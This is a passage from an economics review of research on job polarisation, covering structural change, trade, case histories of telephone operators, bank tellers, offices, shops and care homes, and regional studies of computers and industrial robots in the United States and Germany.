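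Bárány and Siegel argue that polarisation in the United States began in the 1950s, long before computers could have caused it. They ranked occupations by their pay in 1980 and compared changes in employment and average pay over 30-year periods, the earliest from 1950 to 1980. In every period, both measures fell in the middle occupations relative to those at either end. The pattern is less regular in single decades, with only the top gaining in some and only the bottom in others, though polarisation is clear in the 1960s.

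Their explanation starts with output per worker growing faster in manufacturing than in services. If goods and services are poor substitutes, as in Autor and Dorn's model, workers have to move from manufacturing into services, and services have to raise their relative pay to attract them. Factory jobs pay more than low-skilled services, such as shops and entertainment, and less than high-skilled services, such as finance and health. Employment and pay therefore shift from the middle to the two ends.

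When Bárány and Siegel put actual productivity growth into their model, it reproduced about three-quarters of the employment shifts between the three sectors since 1960 and more than 70 percent of the rise in service pay relative to manufacturing pay. Employment shifts between sectors, however, account for only a third to a half of the fall in routine jobs.

Their early date is also hard to reconcile with the task scores, which show routine work increasing in the 1960s, partly because the definitions differ. Bárány and Siegel count all production, construction, transport, sales and office jobs as routine, including truck driving, which Autor and colleagues gave as an example of non-routine manual work. Under this definition, middle-paid jobs can decline relative to other jobs while the amount of routine work rises. The early decline is therefore good evidence that something besides computers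 can reduce middle-paid work, but it does not show that computers had little effect later.

Goos and colleagues object that automation may cause some of the movement between industries, since it saves the most labour where routine work is most common. Their 2014 model, which combines routine-biased technological change and offshoring, explains much of the within-industry and between-industry parts. Bárány and Siegel accept that this could apply from the 1980s but reply that computers are unlikely to explain manufacturing's faster productivity growth between the 1950s and 1980s.

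The choice of productivity measure affects the comparison. Lee and Shin use total factor productivity, which removes the contribution of extra machinery and buildings. By that measure, manufacturing and services grew at roughly the same pace until the early 1980s, when manufacturing pulled ahead. Bárány and Siegel use output per worker, which also rises when firms install more equipment, so the older trend they find may have owed more to investment than to better technology.

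Bárány and Siegel (2018), in *Job polarization, structural transformation and biased technological change*, qualified their earlier account. They found that most of the fall in routine employment took place in manufacturing, but the routine share also fell inside both service sectors. Differences in productivity between sectors cannot explain the decline within services.

A model in which technology differs only between occupations also failed, because it could not match prices, wages and employment together. Bárány and Siegel inferred that routine workers became more productive relative to other workers in all three sectors, but at different rates. If firms need the different kinds of work in fairly fixed proportions, they employ fewer routine workers as those workers become more productive. The task view predicts this pattern, but here there is also a difference between sectors.

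### Trade and offshoring

Foreign competition can produce both kinds of change. Cheap imports shrink manufacturing relative to other industries, while offshoring removes routine jobs inside an industry.

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to Europe grew rapidly. Breemersch and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition explains about 4 percent of the relative growth of high-paid jobs inside European manufacturing, compared with 33 percent for information technology. Chinese competition had a much larger effect on the size of manufacturing, accounting for about a fifth of the fall in factory employment, or 944,000 jobs. The losses were concentrated in the industries with the most middle-paid workers.

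Even if manufacturing's decline had caused all the between-industry polarisation in Europe, the fifth attributable to imports would be only 0.4 of the total 6.3 points. The true figure could be higher, because a consumer boom raises both imports and factory employment, which hides some of the harm from imports.

Estimates for Denmark are larger. *International Trade and Job Polarization* (Keller and Utar, 2016) links Chinese imports to the loss of middle-paid factory jobs, after which workers moved into low-paid services or high-paid work. According to Breemersch and colleagues, these imports explain about a fifth of the national decline in middle-paid employment, after controlling for technology and offshoring.

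Trade and automation also affect different jobs. Intraligi and colleagues cite research by Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who found that Chinese imports reduced both routine and high-skilled employment in American manufacturing. Automation removed routine jobs in other industries too. Lee and Shin take polarisation within services as a sign that trade may not have been the main cause. Trade can still affect services, because firms can move clerical work abroad and factories that close stop buying from local suppliers.

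Offshoring is harder to separate from automation because both affect routine work. For their 2014 paper, Goos and colleagues used 415 news reports of European companies moving work abroad to choose a measure of how easily firms can offshore each occupation. This measure had a correlation of 0.46 with how routine the occupation is. In their 2011 analysis, they had attributed a larger role to automation than to offshoring.

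Breemersch and colleagues instead measured offshoring by the foreign content of each industry's exports. They found no significant link with polarisation after controlling for each country's year-to-year changes. Offshoring can also preserve middle-paid jobs in the countries that receive the work. Low-paid jobs made up a shrinking share of employment within industries throughout central and southern Europe, and the researchers suggest that new foreign-owned factories may be one reason.

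### Spending by richer households

Growing inequality could also add low-paid jobs through high earners' spending on services. Intraligi and colleagues report an estimate by Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa that this spending explains about a third of the growth in American demand for the least-skilled workers since the 1990s. But Goos and colleagues found that the effects of income on demand were relatively unimportant in Europe.

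The explanation fits the European finding that low-paid work grew mainly because the industries that provide it expanded. Richer customers can explain why restaurants hire more waiters, for example. The explanation works less well for the middle of the pay scale, because it doesn't account for banks employing fewer clerks.

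## Histories of single sectors: telephone exchanges, banks, offices, shops and care

Comparisons between industries show where routine jobs disappeared, but not which tasks machines took over or what the workers did next. Those details help explain why telephone exchanges stopped hiring most of the young women they had relied on, why banks kept their tellers for decades before cutting their numbers, and why care homes have continued to hire.

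### Telephone exchanges

Until the late 1910s, operators connected almost every American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States did this job. The share was about 4 percent among working women who were young, white and born in the country, the group from which telephone companies mostly hired. The job paid a middling wage for a young woman. Employers wanted clear speech, legible handwriting and quick arithmetic. AT&T, the dominant company, hired no Black operators until after 1940.

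Connecting calls by hand was routine work, but it became harder as the network grew. A network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and nearly 50 million for 10,000 subscribers, about the most that one exchange could serve. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, conclude that AT&T mechanised mainly because of this growing complexity rather than labour market conditions. With the new equipment, callers turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where switches completed the circuit. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which required more experience.

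Similar cities switched to dialling at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. In cities of this size the telephone company usually converted all its customers at once, and the changeover took a few minutes. After the switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover.

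The women who lost these jobs are hard to follow through census records because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used family trees that genealogists had built online to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

A switch to dialling made an operator 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job a decade later, a reduction of about a third. The effect was limited because many operators would have left anyway, with turnover as high as 40 percent a year. Operators over 25, the women most likely to have made a career of the job, became about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. The switch moved operators of all ages who still had jobs into occupations that paid about 5 percent less. That figure uses the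 typical pay of each occupation, so it misses anyone who earned less than was typical in her new occupation.

A government survey from the time covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch to dialling fared better. The table shows how the jobs of working women aged 16 to 25 changed in cities that made the switch, relative to other cities.

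| Occupation | Change in share of young working women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Telephone operators** | −1.51 |
| **Restaurant workers** | +0.81 |
| **Typists, stenographers and secretaries** | +0.52 |
| **Beauty salon workers** | +0.12 |
| **Sales clerks** | +0.08 |
| **Office-machine operators** | +0.05 |
| **Other office clerks** | −0.26 |

*White, American-born women. The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are not statistically significant.*

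Secretarial work paid about as much as operating a telephone switchboard, and restaurant work paid less. Women under 21 moved mainly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

The proportion of young women in work did not change detectably. But the operator jobs lost equalled only 0.66 percent of all young women, employed or not, and a fall of that size in the employment rate would be within the margin of error. Wages did not clearly fall, though the estimates are consistent with a change of 10 percent in either direction. The evidence that the labour market absorbed the loss is therefore good, but less precise than the evidence that the jobs disappeared.

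Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the new jobs arose because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor hires a stenographer to take patient notes. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain the new jobs, because rates usually went up after a switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. But in manufacturing cities, which had fewer openings for women, and in places that the Great Depression hit hardest, the loss of operator jobs appears to have outweighed the creation of new ones.

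### Banks

Cash machines do a large part of a teller's routine work, yet American banks employed more tellers after installing hundreds of thousands of the machines. The economist James Bessen collected the figures and explained them in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015) reports from his data that the number of machines rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

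Bessen argues that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. On those figures, for every 20 urban tellers in 1988 there were about 19 in 2004 (13 × 1.43). New branches therefore made up for most, though not quite all, of the teller jobs that the machines replaced.

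Econlife concludes that the cash machine increased the number of bank tellers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) describes teller numbers as steady or slightly rising while the machines spread. This more careful description is better because lawmakers were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, and some of the new branches would have opened without the machines.

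The number of tellers also grew slowly. Total American employment rose by more than a quarter between 1985 and 2002, five times as fast as teller employment. Tellers' share of employment therefore fell, even though tellers in this period are a famous example of a job that survived automation.

Later figures are much worse for tellers. The 1970 and 2010 figures below come from *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study by the University of Michigan's Ford School. The 2016 figure is official but taken from the careers website CareerPlanner, which reproduces it. The 2025 and 2035 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

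| Year | Bank tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| **1970** | under 300,000 |
| **1985** | 500,000 |
| **2002** | 527,000 |
| **2010** | about 600,000 |
| **2016** | 502,700 |
| **2025** | 339,200 |
| **2035 (projected)** | 294,500 |

*The sources may count tellers in slightly different ways.*

A third of the jobs disappeared between 2016 and 2025. The official projection in 2016 was a loss of 41,700 jobs over ten years, but almost four times as many were lost in nine.

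Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but customers who can deposit a cheque by photographing it at home now have less reason to visit one. Banks closed about a fifth of their branches between 2014 and 2024. The number of tellers fell faster, so the remaining branches must also employ fewer of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects video kiosks, which let one teller serve several branches, and more capable cash machines to continue the decline in tellers.

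Tellers now earn a median of $43,030 a year, and even a teller at the 90th percentile earns slightly less than the median American worker. Some become loan officers, whose median pay is $76,690, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not report how many. It still expects about 26,800 teller openings a year, all to replace people who leave. A bank can therefore cut its teller numbers substantially without dismissing anyone, by leaving some vacancies unfilled.

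Automation does not necessarily lead to more interesting work for those who stay. In a preliminary study, *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*, Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues (2026) followed staff at a Latin American bank with more than 10,000 employees. In 2018 the bank launched an app that let customers open accounts and take out small loans. The bank laid nobody off and wanted branch staff to use the time saved for more complex work, such as lending to small businesses.

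Output per worker rose by roughly 20 percent on the study's headline figure and by about 11 percent on another. But the account managers used the extra time to process more simple transactions, because the bank still judged them on those. They moved into business lending only after January 2021, when the bank began to change how it assessed their performance. Long-serving employees were slower to change, and good managers helped mainly the newer ones. The same software could therefore have made jobs more or less routine, depending on what the bank rewarded. This bank had also committed to keeping its staff, and a bank under pressure to cut costs might have employed fewer people instead.

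### Offices

Many would-be telephone operators became secretaries instead, and parts of that work were later automated too. Up to about 1980, new technology mostly helped clerks do more, and their numbers grew. Then word processors let managers type their own letters, email replaced much of the post and telephone messages, and accounting software prepared bills.

Deming and colleagues estimate that secretaries, administrative assistants, typists and proofreaders held 5.8 percent of American jobs in 1990 and 2.2 percent in 2024. The share held by financial, billing and information-processing clerks fell from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. Together, the two groups' share fell by 4.5 percentage points, which is about 7 million jobs in an economy of today's size. Far more jobs were lost than in the telephone exchanges, but the decline took more than thirty years and no single machine caused it.

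Offices also added well-paid jobs. The United States had 4 million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, and 3.5 million more people in business and financial operations. These jobs pay much more than clerical work, but former secretaries did not necessarily get them. About two-thirds of workers in management and business have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of those in sales and administrative support. An office can shift towards better-paid jobs by hiring graduates while its clerks retire or leave.

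Job counts also miss changes in what a secretary does, which job advertisements can reveal. In a 2020 study, the economist Enghin Atalay and three co-authors analysed job advertisements that American newspapers printed between 1950 and 2000. Employers asked for less and less routine work and for more analysis and dealing with people. A substantial part of this shift happened within job titles, so studies that give each occupation a fixed set of tasks understate how far routine work declined.

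Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe studied more recent online advertisements for office and administrative jobs. When a firm began to require new software for a job, it also required more skills and added tasks that better-qualified staff had previously done. In places where offices adopted more of this technology, they employed fewer support staff, but the graduates among those staff earned more. The remaining secretaries may therefore have harder and better-paid jobs than those who left. Danieli found that the return to skill fell in routine work as a whole, but both findings could be true because his categories also include factory work and cashiers.

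Advertisements also have limits as evidence. They describe the person an employer hopes to hire, and a longer list of requirements may reflect a weak job market in which firms can be more selective. They omit tasks too obvious to mention. An employer advertising for a secretary in 2000 is unlikely to have listed answering the telephone, even if it took up half the working day.

### Shops

Retail sales jobs held steady at about 7.5 percent of American employment from 2003 to 2013. By 2023 their share had fallen to 5.7 percent, and there were 850,000 fewer of them. Total employment grew by 14.5 percent over that decade, so the share would have fallen to about 6.6 percent even if the number of retail sales jobs had stayed the same. Roughly half of the decline in share therefore came from growth in total employment, and the other half from the loss of retail sales jobs.

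A sales assistant tells customers what is available, helps them choose and takes their money. Online shops do all three with software, and Deming and colleagues note that retailers such as Amazon were using machine learning to set prices, recommend products and manage stock well before ChatGPT. Online sales rose from 7 percent of retail sales in 2015 to 15.6 percent in 2024. Output per worker in retail has recently grown by 4 to 5 percent a year, against an average of 2 percent across the economy. Deming and colleagues compare this with manufacturing half a century ago, when productivity rose quickly and production jobs declined, but they call the evidence that artificial intelligence caused the loss of sales jobs only suggestive.

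Some of the work has passed to customers instead of machines. At a self-service checkout, the shopper scans and packs the goods. The store saves a cashier's wages, but the total effort hardly changes, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo use the automated checkout as an example of a "so-so" technology, one that displaces workers without raising productivity much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashiers, whose median pay is $15.81 an hour, to fall by 200,600, or 6 percent, between 2025 and 2035.

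Online shopping also creates paid work out of tasks that customers used to do themselves, such as taking products off the shelf and bringing them home. Between 2013 and 2023 the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, and the number of light-truck delivery drivers rose by 29 percent, twice as fast as total employment. The increase in stockers and order fillers alone was larger than the loss of sales jobs, although some of these workers are in ordinary shops.

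These warehouses also use machines. At one north of Boston that Bessen described in 2015, robots carried shelves to a workstation, where a person picked and packed the item. Each robot did the work of one and a half people. Yet Bessen's *Tellers, toil and technology* (2015) reports that warehouse managers were struggling to hire enough workers with the skills to use the new technology. Orders were growing fast enough to offset the labour the robots saved.

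Stocking pays about as much as selling in a shop, and delivery driving somewhat more, so the shift from sales to these jobs did little to move people up or down the pay scale. But it changed who could easily do the work, because skill with customers gives no particular advantage in a warehouse, and the new jobs are often far from the shopping centres that lost the old ones. The national totals do not show how many sales workers made the move.

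### Care

Health support, which includes home aides, is the only group of low-paid service jobs that has clearly gained employment share over the past twenty years. A care worker may have to lift a frail person out of bed, notice that she is in pain and persuade her to eat. Every resident's body and mood are different, and a mistake can cause an injury. Engineers cannot simplify the surroundings as they would in a factory, because the residents live there. Low wages also give care homes less reason to automate. If technology does make care cheaper, families and governments may well buy more of it. Deming and colleagues argue that people want more health care as they grow richer, so higher productivity is unlikely to reduce health care employment by much.

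Japan is the best place to study what happens when care homes adopt robots, because it has an old population and too few care workers, and its government subsidises the machines. Some robots help lift residents or move them around. Others are more like sensors and alert staff when a resident gets out of bed.

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka published a study of staffing in Japanese nursing homes in 2021. They used regional differences in subsidies for robots to isolate the robots' effect, because well-run homes may be more likely to buy them. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, possibly because they worked fewer night shifts.

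The same economists later followed homes over time and again found that employment and staff retention rose with robot use, most clearly with monitoring robots. Staff spent more time on tasks that need a human touch. On a night shift, a sensor takes over the routine checks on sleeping residents and leaves the physical care to the staff.

The anthropologist James Wright reached a less favourable view after observing a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots: a lifting machine, a furry mechanical seal and a small humanoid that led exercises. The robots saved some work but created more, because staff had to fetch them, set them up, clean them and watch over the residents who used them. One home cannot show how well such machines work in general, but Wright's account is a reason not to read the rise in staffing as pure success, since a home might need more people partly because of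 the work its robots create.

If care homes need subsidies to buy robots even when they cannot find enough staff, the robots are probably not yet a cheap substitute for care workers. The studies therefore describe an early stage, in which robots do a small part of the job. They do not show how a machine that could wash and dress residents would affect employment.

### Why the outcomes differed

The number of jobs that survive depends on how much labour the machine saves and how much more of the product people buy:

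jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − share of labour saved) × (output after ÷ output before)

AT&T expected dialling to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. After a cut that large, calls would have to increase fivefold to keep every operator employed. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an urban branch by 35 percent, so banks needed only 54 percent more branches to employ as many tellers as before. They opened 43 percent more. In care, automation saves almost no labour, so almost any increase in demand adds jobs.

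| | Tasks automated | Demand | Speed | Pay in the jobs that grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telephone exchanges** | Nearly all local calls | Grew fast | Minutes in a city, about 60 years nationally | Similar in offices, lower in restaurants |
| **Banks** | Cash handling, then most simple transactions | More branches at first, then fewer | Decades of stability, then a fall of a third in nine years | Higher for loan officers, unknown for most leavers |
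| **Offices** | Typing, filing and billing | Grew for analysis and management | Over 30 years | Much higher, but mostly for graduates |
| **Shops** | Advising customers and taking payment | Moved online | About 10 years | Similar or somewhat higher |
| **Care** | Night checks and a little lifting | Growing as populations age | Slow | Low, in care itself |

Demand for telephone calls grew fast enough to hide the losses for a while. The industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, by which time a third of AT&T's telephones had dials. In 1940, when 60 percent had dials, it still employed 153,000. But young white women's share of these jobs fell from 69 percent to 28 percent between 1920 and 1940, because the remaining work went to experienced operators rather than beginners.

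A slow change gives workers time to retire or choose another career, but the national pace can hide abrupt local changes. Although dialling did not reach the whole AT&T network until 1978, some cities switched overnight, and a 35-year-old operator in one of them did not have that time. Secretaries faced a larger decline overall, but it came through separate decisions by many employers, who could achieve more of it by leaving vacancies unfilled.

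Only the telephone exchanges produced something like polarisation on their own, with some young women moving to jobs with similar pay and others to lower-paid service work. Offices shifted towards better-paid jobs, and shops replaced one kind of modestly paid work with another. The national U shape of the 2000s was the sum of such different changes, so its disappearance after 2016 need not mean that automation had stopped in any of these sectors.

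### What a case history cannot prove

The number of bank tellers rose after the cash machine arrived, but so did population, income and the number of places where banks could legally open, so nobody knows how many tellers banks would employ if the machine had never existed. The histories of offices and shops have the same weakness. Feigenbaum and Gross have much stronger evidence because they can compare cities that had switched to automatic telephone exchanges with cities that had not.

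Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities, so their results leave out any effect of dialling on wages or hiring that was equal across the country, including in cities that had not yet switched. The jobs they study also made up about 2 percent of young women's employment, at a time when offices were hiring. A technology that reduced work in offices, shops and banks at once would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that dialling affected a smaller share of all jobs than software, robots or artificial intelligence might, but argue that it removed those jobs unusually abruptly.

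The period a history covers can also reverse its conclusion. A history of bank tellers from 1985 to 2002 makes cash machines look harmless to employment, while one that starts in 2010 shows little but job losses. Japanese care homes may be at an early stage of automation, as banks were in the first period.

The histories that get written are also biased towards changes that are easy to date and that visibly eliminate an occupation. Telephone operators had their own census code, and local newspapers announced the day each city switched to automatic exchanges. A program that saves every accountant or nurse twenty minutes a day has no such date, and its total effect could be larger even if no occupation visibly disappears.

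## Comparing regions: computers in local economies and robots in factories

Feigenbaum and Gross could date the switch to automatic telephone exchanges city by city. Most technologies have no such local date. Firms all over the United States could buy the same computers at much the same price, but a city full of insurance offices had more use for them than a farming district did. If computers replace routine workers, jobs should have changed more in the city than in the farming district.

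Researchers record each region's mix of jobs or industries before a technology spread, then compare how employment and wages later changed in regions with different mixes. Comparing regions captures effects that comparing industries misses. A clerk who loses her job at an insurer may take a job in a restaurant, or she may stop eating out, and the region's figures include both effects. American researchers usually divide the mainland into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work.

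### Computers and low-paid services

Autor and Dorn used commuting zones to test their 2013 model, in which computers push less-educated workers out of routine jobs and into personal services. They classified the most routine third of occupations in 1980 as routine and calculated the share of each zone's workers in them.

Between 1980 and 2005, zones that began with a larger routine share adopted more computers per worker and lost more routine jobs. Their less-educated workers moved into low-paid services such as cleaning, catering and care. In a zone whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's at the start of a decade, these services' share of the hours worked by people who had not been to college typically grew by about 1 percentage point more over that decade. Nationally, their share of all hours worked rose by about 30 percent over the 25 years.

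In the zones with the most routine work, wages grew fastest at the two ends of the pay scale. These zones also attracted more graduates, whose spending may explain part of the growth in services. Autor and Dorn's result held when they controlled for how easily firms could move local jobs abroad. They also predicted each zone's share of routine work from its industries in 1950, so a temporary boom in office work around 1980 is unlikely to explain the result.

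Autor and Dorn's results are good evidence that the loss of routine jobs and the growth of low-paid services are connected, because both happened in the same places. However, they do not resolve Mishel and colleagues' objection about timing, because a comparison of zones cannot explain why service employment and service wages grew in different years nationally.

### How to measure a region's exposure to robots

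An industrial robot works without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Lifts and looms are not industrial robots, because each does only one task. The International Federation of Robotics surveys suppliers every year to estimate how many robots each industry has in each country, but its data do not show which towns the robots are in.

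Researchers fill this gap with a shift-share measure, which combines the change in each industry (the shift) with that industry's share of local jobs:

region's exposure = Σ (industry's share of the region's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, food processors add 2 and other employers add none.

| | Share of jobs in car-making | Share of jobs in food processing | Exposure (robots per thousand workers) |
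|---|---|---|---|
| **Region A** | 10% | 10% | 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 2.2 |
| **Region B** | 1% | 20% | 0.01 × 20 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.6 |

Region A's exposure is higher by an estimated 1.6 robots per thousand workers. Nobody has counted the robots in either region, and the estimate assumes that car plants in both bought robots at the same rate.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) adjusted this measure by subtracting the robots that an industry would have needed just to keep up with its own growth. If an industry had 5 robots per thousand workers, added 4 and increased its output by 20 percent, the adjusted increase is 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. To check the measure, they confirmed that zones with higher exposure had more robot integrators, the firms that install and program robots.

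Exposure alone does not establish cause. American carmakers might buy robots because unions have raised wages, and the higher wages could also cost jobs directly. A slump in Detroit could also change both hiring and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to predict adoption in the same American industries. A wage dispute in Detroit should not affect what a Swedish car plant buys, so any pattern common to Europe and the United States more plausibly reflects improvements in the robots themselves.

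This method fails if something else, such as Chinese competition, hurt the same industries everywhere and drove them to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that output was growing in the industries that adopted the most robots. Within manufacturing, these industries also tended to face less new competition from China than others. Employment and wages in the most exposed zones followed no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread.

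### Robots in the United States

Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an increase of this size lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no increase. In the two-region example, the employment rate would fall by about 0.6 percentage points more in Region A than in Region B.

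One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, so each robot eliminated roughly six jobs in its zone (0.0039 ÷ 0.0006). Just over a third of the losses were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, where demand fell because local people had less to spend.

The hardest-hit occupations were routine manual ones, including machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. No group of occupations clearly gained. The employment rate fell by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 for women. Men lost jobs mainly in factories, and women mainly elsewhere. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits. A later study by Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026), cited in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), also found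 that some workers displaced by robots went on to receive disability benefits.

These effects do not amount to polarisation. Robots removed many middle-paid factory jobs, but wages fell most clearly below the 35th percentile, and even people with postgraduate degrees did not gain. Among workers without a college degree, losses extended to the 85th percentile of that group.

Robots and computers affected different places, which helps explain why these results differ from Autor and Dorn's. Across industries, the correlation between robot adoption and the share of routine jobs was almost zero. When Acemoglu and Restrepo measured exposure to investment in information technology in the same way, they found no loss of employment or wages. Computers appear to have moved people between kinds of work, while robots reduced the total amount of work in the zones that used them.

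Part of the job loss may be temporary. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect shrank from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, but the wage effect grew from 0.77 to 1.13 percent. They suggest that lower wages may eventually have brought back some of the jobs.

### Robots in Germany

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014, again using robot adoption in other countries to isolate the causal effect. The average district's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers. The increase was largest in Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

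Robots had almost no effect on a district's total employment. One additional robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.47 percent and increased employment in the rest of the local economy by 0.72 percent. Each robot therefore eliminated about 1.7 factory jobs and added about 2.0 jobs elsewhere. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither differs clearly from zero under the study's more cautious standard errors. There is stronger evidence that any total job loss was smaller than the one in the United States.

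Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, which include information technology, contract cleaning and security. Employment in hotels, restaurants and hairdressing hardly grew, so this was not the shift into personal services that Autor and Dorn describe. Some of the growth may also come from reclassifying existing jobs. If a car plant outsources its cleaning, the cleaners move from manufacturing to services in the statistics but do the same work. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged such outsourcing, though they did not test it.

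Social security records allowed them to divide the loss of factory jobs between groups of workers.

| Situation in 1994 | Effect on factory jobs in 2014 |
|---|---|
| **Factory worker, later at the same plant** | +0.17 |
| **Factory worker, later at another plant** | −0.25 |
| **Not yet in the labour market** | −0.25 |
| **Working in another sector** | −0.05 |
| **Working in another district** | 0.00 |
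| **Not employed** | −0.09 |
| **Total** | **−0.47** |

*Effect of one additional robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of manufacturing employment in 1994.*

Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay at their original plant, though those who left found it harder to get another factory job. Over half of the factory jobs lost were ones that young people would otherwise have taken when they started work. More young people began their careers in services instead, and services gained at least as many jobs as factories lost.

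About three-quarters of the additional retention came from workers who stayed at their plant but moved to a different occupation, usually one with more abstract tasks, fewer routine tasks and higher typical pay. Young people also adapted. In districts with more robots, a growing share of workers under 30 had university degrees and a shrinking share had completed apprenticeships. In *Training or Retiring?*, Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues examine how workers in German regions adjusted through formal training over the same two decades. They say economists understand this process much less well than the effects on jobs and wages.

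### Why the two countries differ

The German and American results differ mostly outside manufacturing. The table splits the six American jobs lost per robot between manufacturing and other sectors, in proportion to the losses Acemoglu and Restrepo found in each.

| Local jobs per additional robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturing** | about −2 | −1.7 |
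| **Other sectors** | about −4 | +2.0 |
| **Total** | about −6 | +0.3 |

*The two studies define employment differently, so small differences mean little.*

Stronger protection for German workers is one possible reason. Dauth and colleagues compared districts in regions with above-average and below-average union membership. One additional robot per thousand workers cut factory employment by 0.26 percent where unions were stronger and by 0.75 percent where they were weaker. The number of workers who stayed at their plant also rose twice as much where unions were stronger. This suggests that employers kept people partly because dismissing them was difficult, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish the difference firmly, and the regions may have differed in other ways.

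Job protection could also have helped the rest of the local economy. Robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, so factory workers kept their wages and went on spending them. That could explain why German shops and builders avoided the losses their American counterparts suffered, but not why business services grew.

Exports may help explain that growth. The gains in services came mainly from robots in car-making, and Germany sells many of its cars abroad. If robots make cars cheaper and foreign customers buy more of them, manufacturers need more engineers, software and logistics from nearby firms. The productivity effect would then be large enough to offset displacement. Dauth and colleagues see this as a likely link between automation and trade, but nobody has tested it by comparing American and German car towns.

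Germany's ageing population is another difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that a shortage of middle-aged production workers led countries such as Germany to develop and adopt robots early. Robots that fill vacancies don't displace workers, which would help explain the mild effects in German factories. This explanation fits less well with the finding that young people got fewer factory jobs.

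### How much depends on car plants

In the American measure, car-making's share of local jobs also explains much of the variation in exposure between zones, at 67 percent. Anything else that harmed car towns after 1990, such as a loss of customers to foreign brands, could therefore look like an effect of robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo responded by measuring exposure to robots in car-making separately from exposure in all other industries. One additional robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points in car-making and by 0.37 points in other industries. Leaving out the most exposed 1 percent of zones, including Detroit, increased the overall estimate to 0.57 points. This reply is convincing on employment but less convincing on wages, because the wage estimate for other industries is much less precise and in some versions is not statistically significant.

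In Germany, robots reduced factory employment by similar amounts whether they were in car plants or elsewhere. But the offsetting gains in service jobs came mainly from robots in car-making, so the German result gives little reason to expect services to absorb workers whom robots displace in other industries.

The small number of industries also makes the results look more precise than they are. The American study covers 722 zones but only 19 industries, so two car towns in different states are not really independent evidence. Using standard errors that allow for this made little difference to the American estimates, but it made the German estimates for manufacturing and services noticeably less certain.

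### From local losses to a national total

Firms added about 120,000 robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007. If each robot eliminated roughly six jobs, the total loss would have been about 750,000 jobs, but that figure is misleading because a comparison between zones leaves out any effect that all zones share. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers across the country have more money to spend on other things, and the extra profits go to shareholders who may live far from the factory.

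Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these shared gains with a model of trade between zones. With the gains included, one additional robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot then reduces employment by 3.3 jobs instead of six. The model assumes, among other things, that robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent and do the work of three people. Reasonable changes to these assumptions do not alter the result much, but Acemoglu and Restrepo still advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones.

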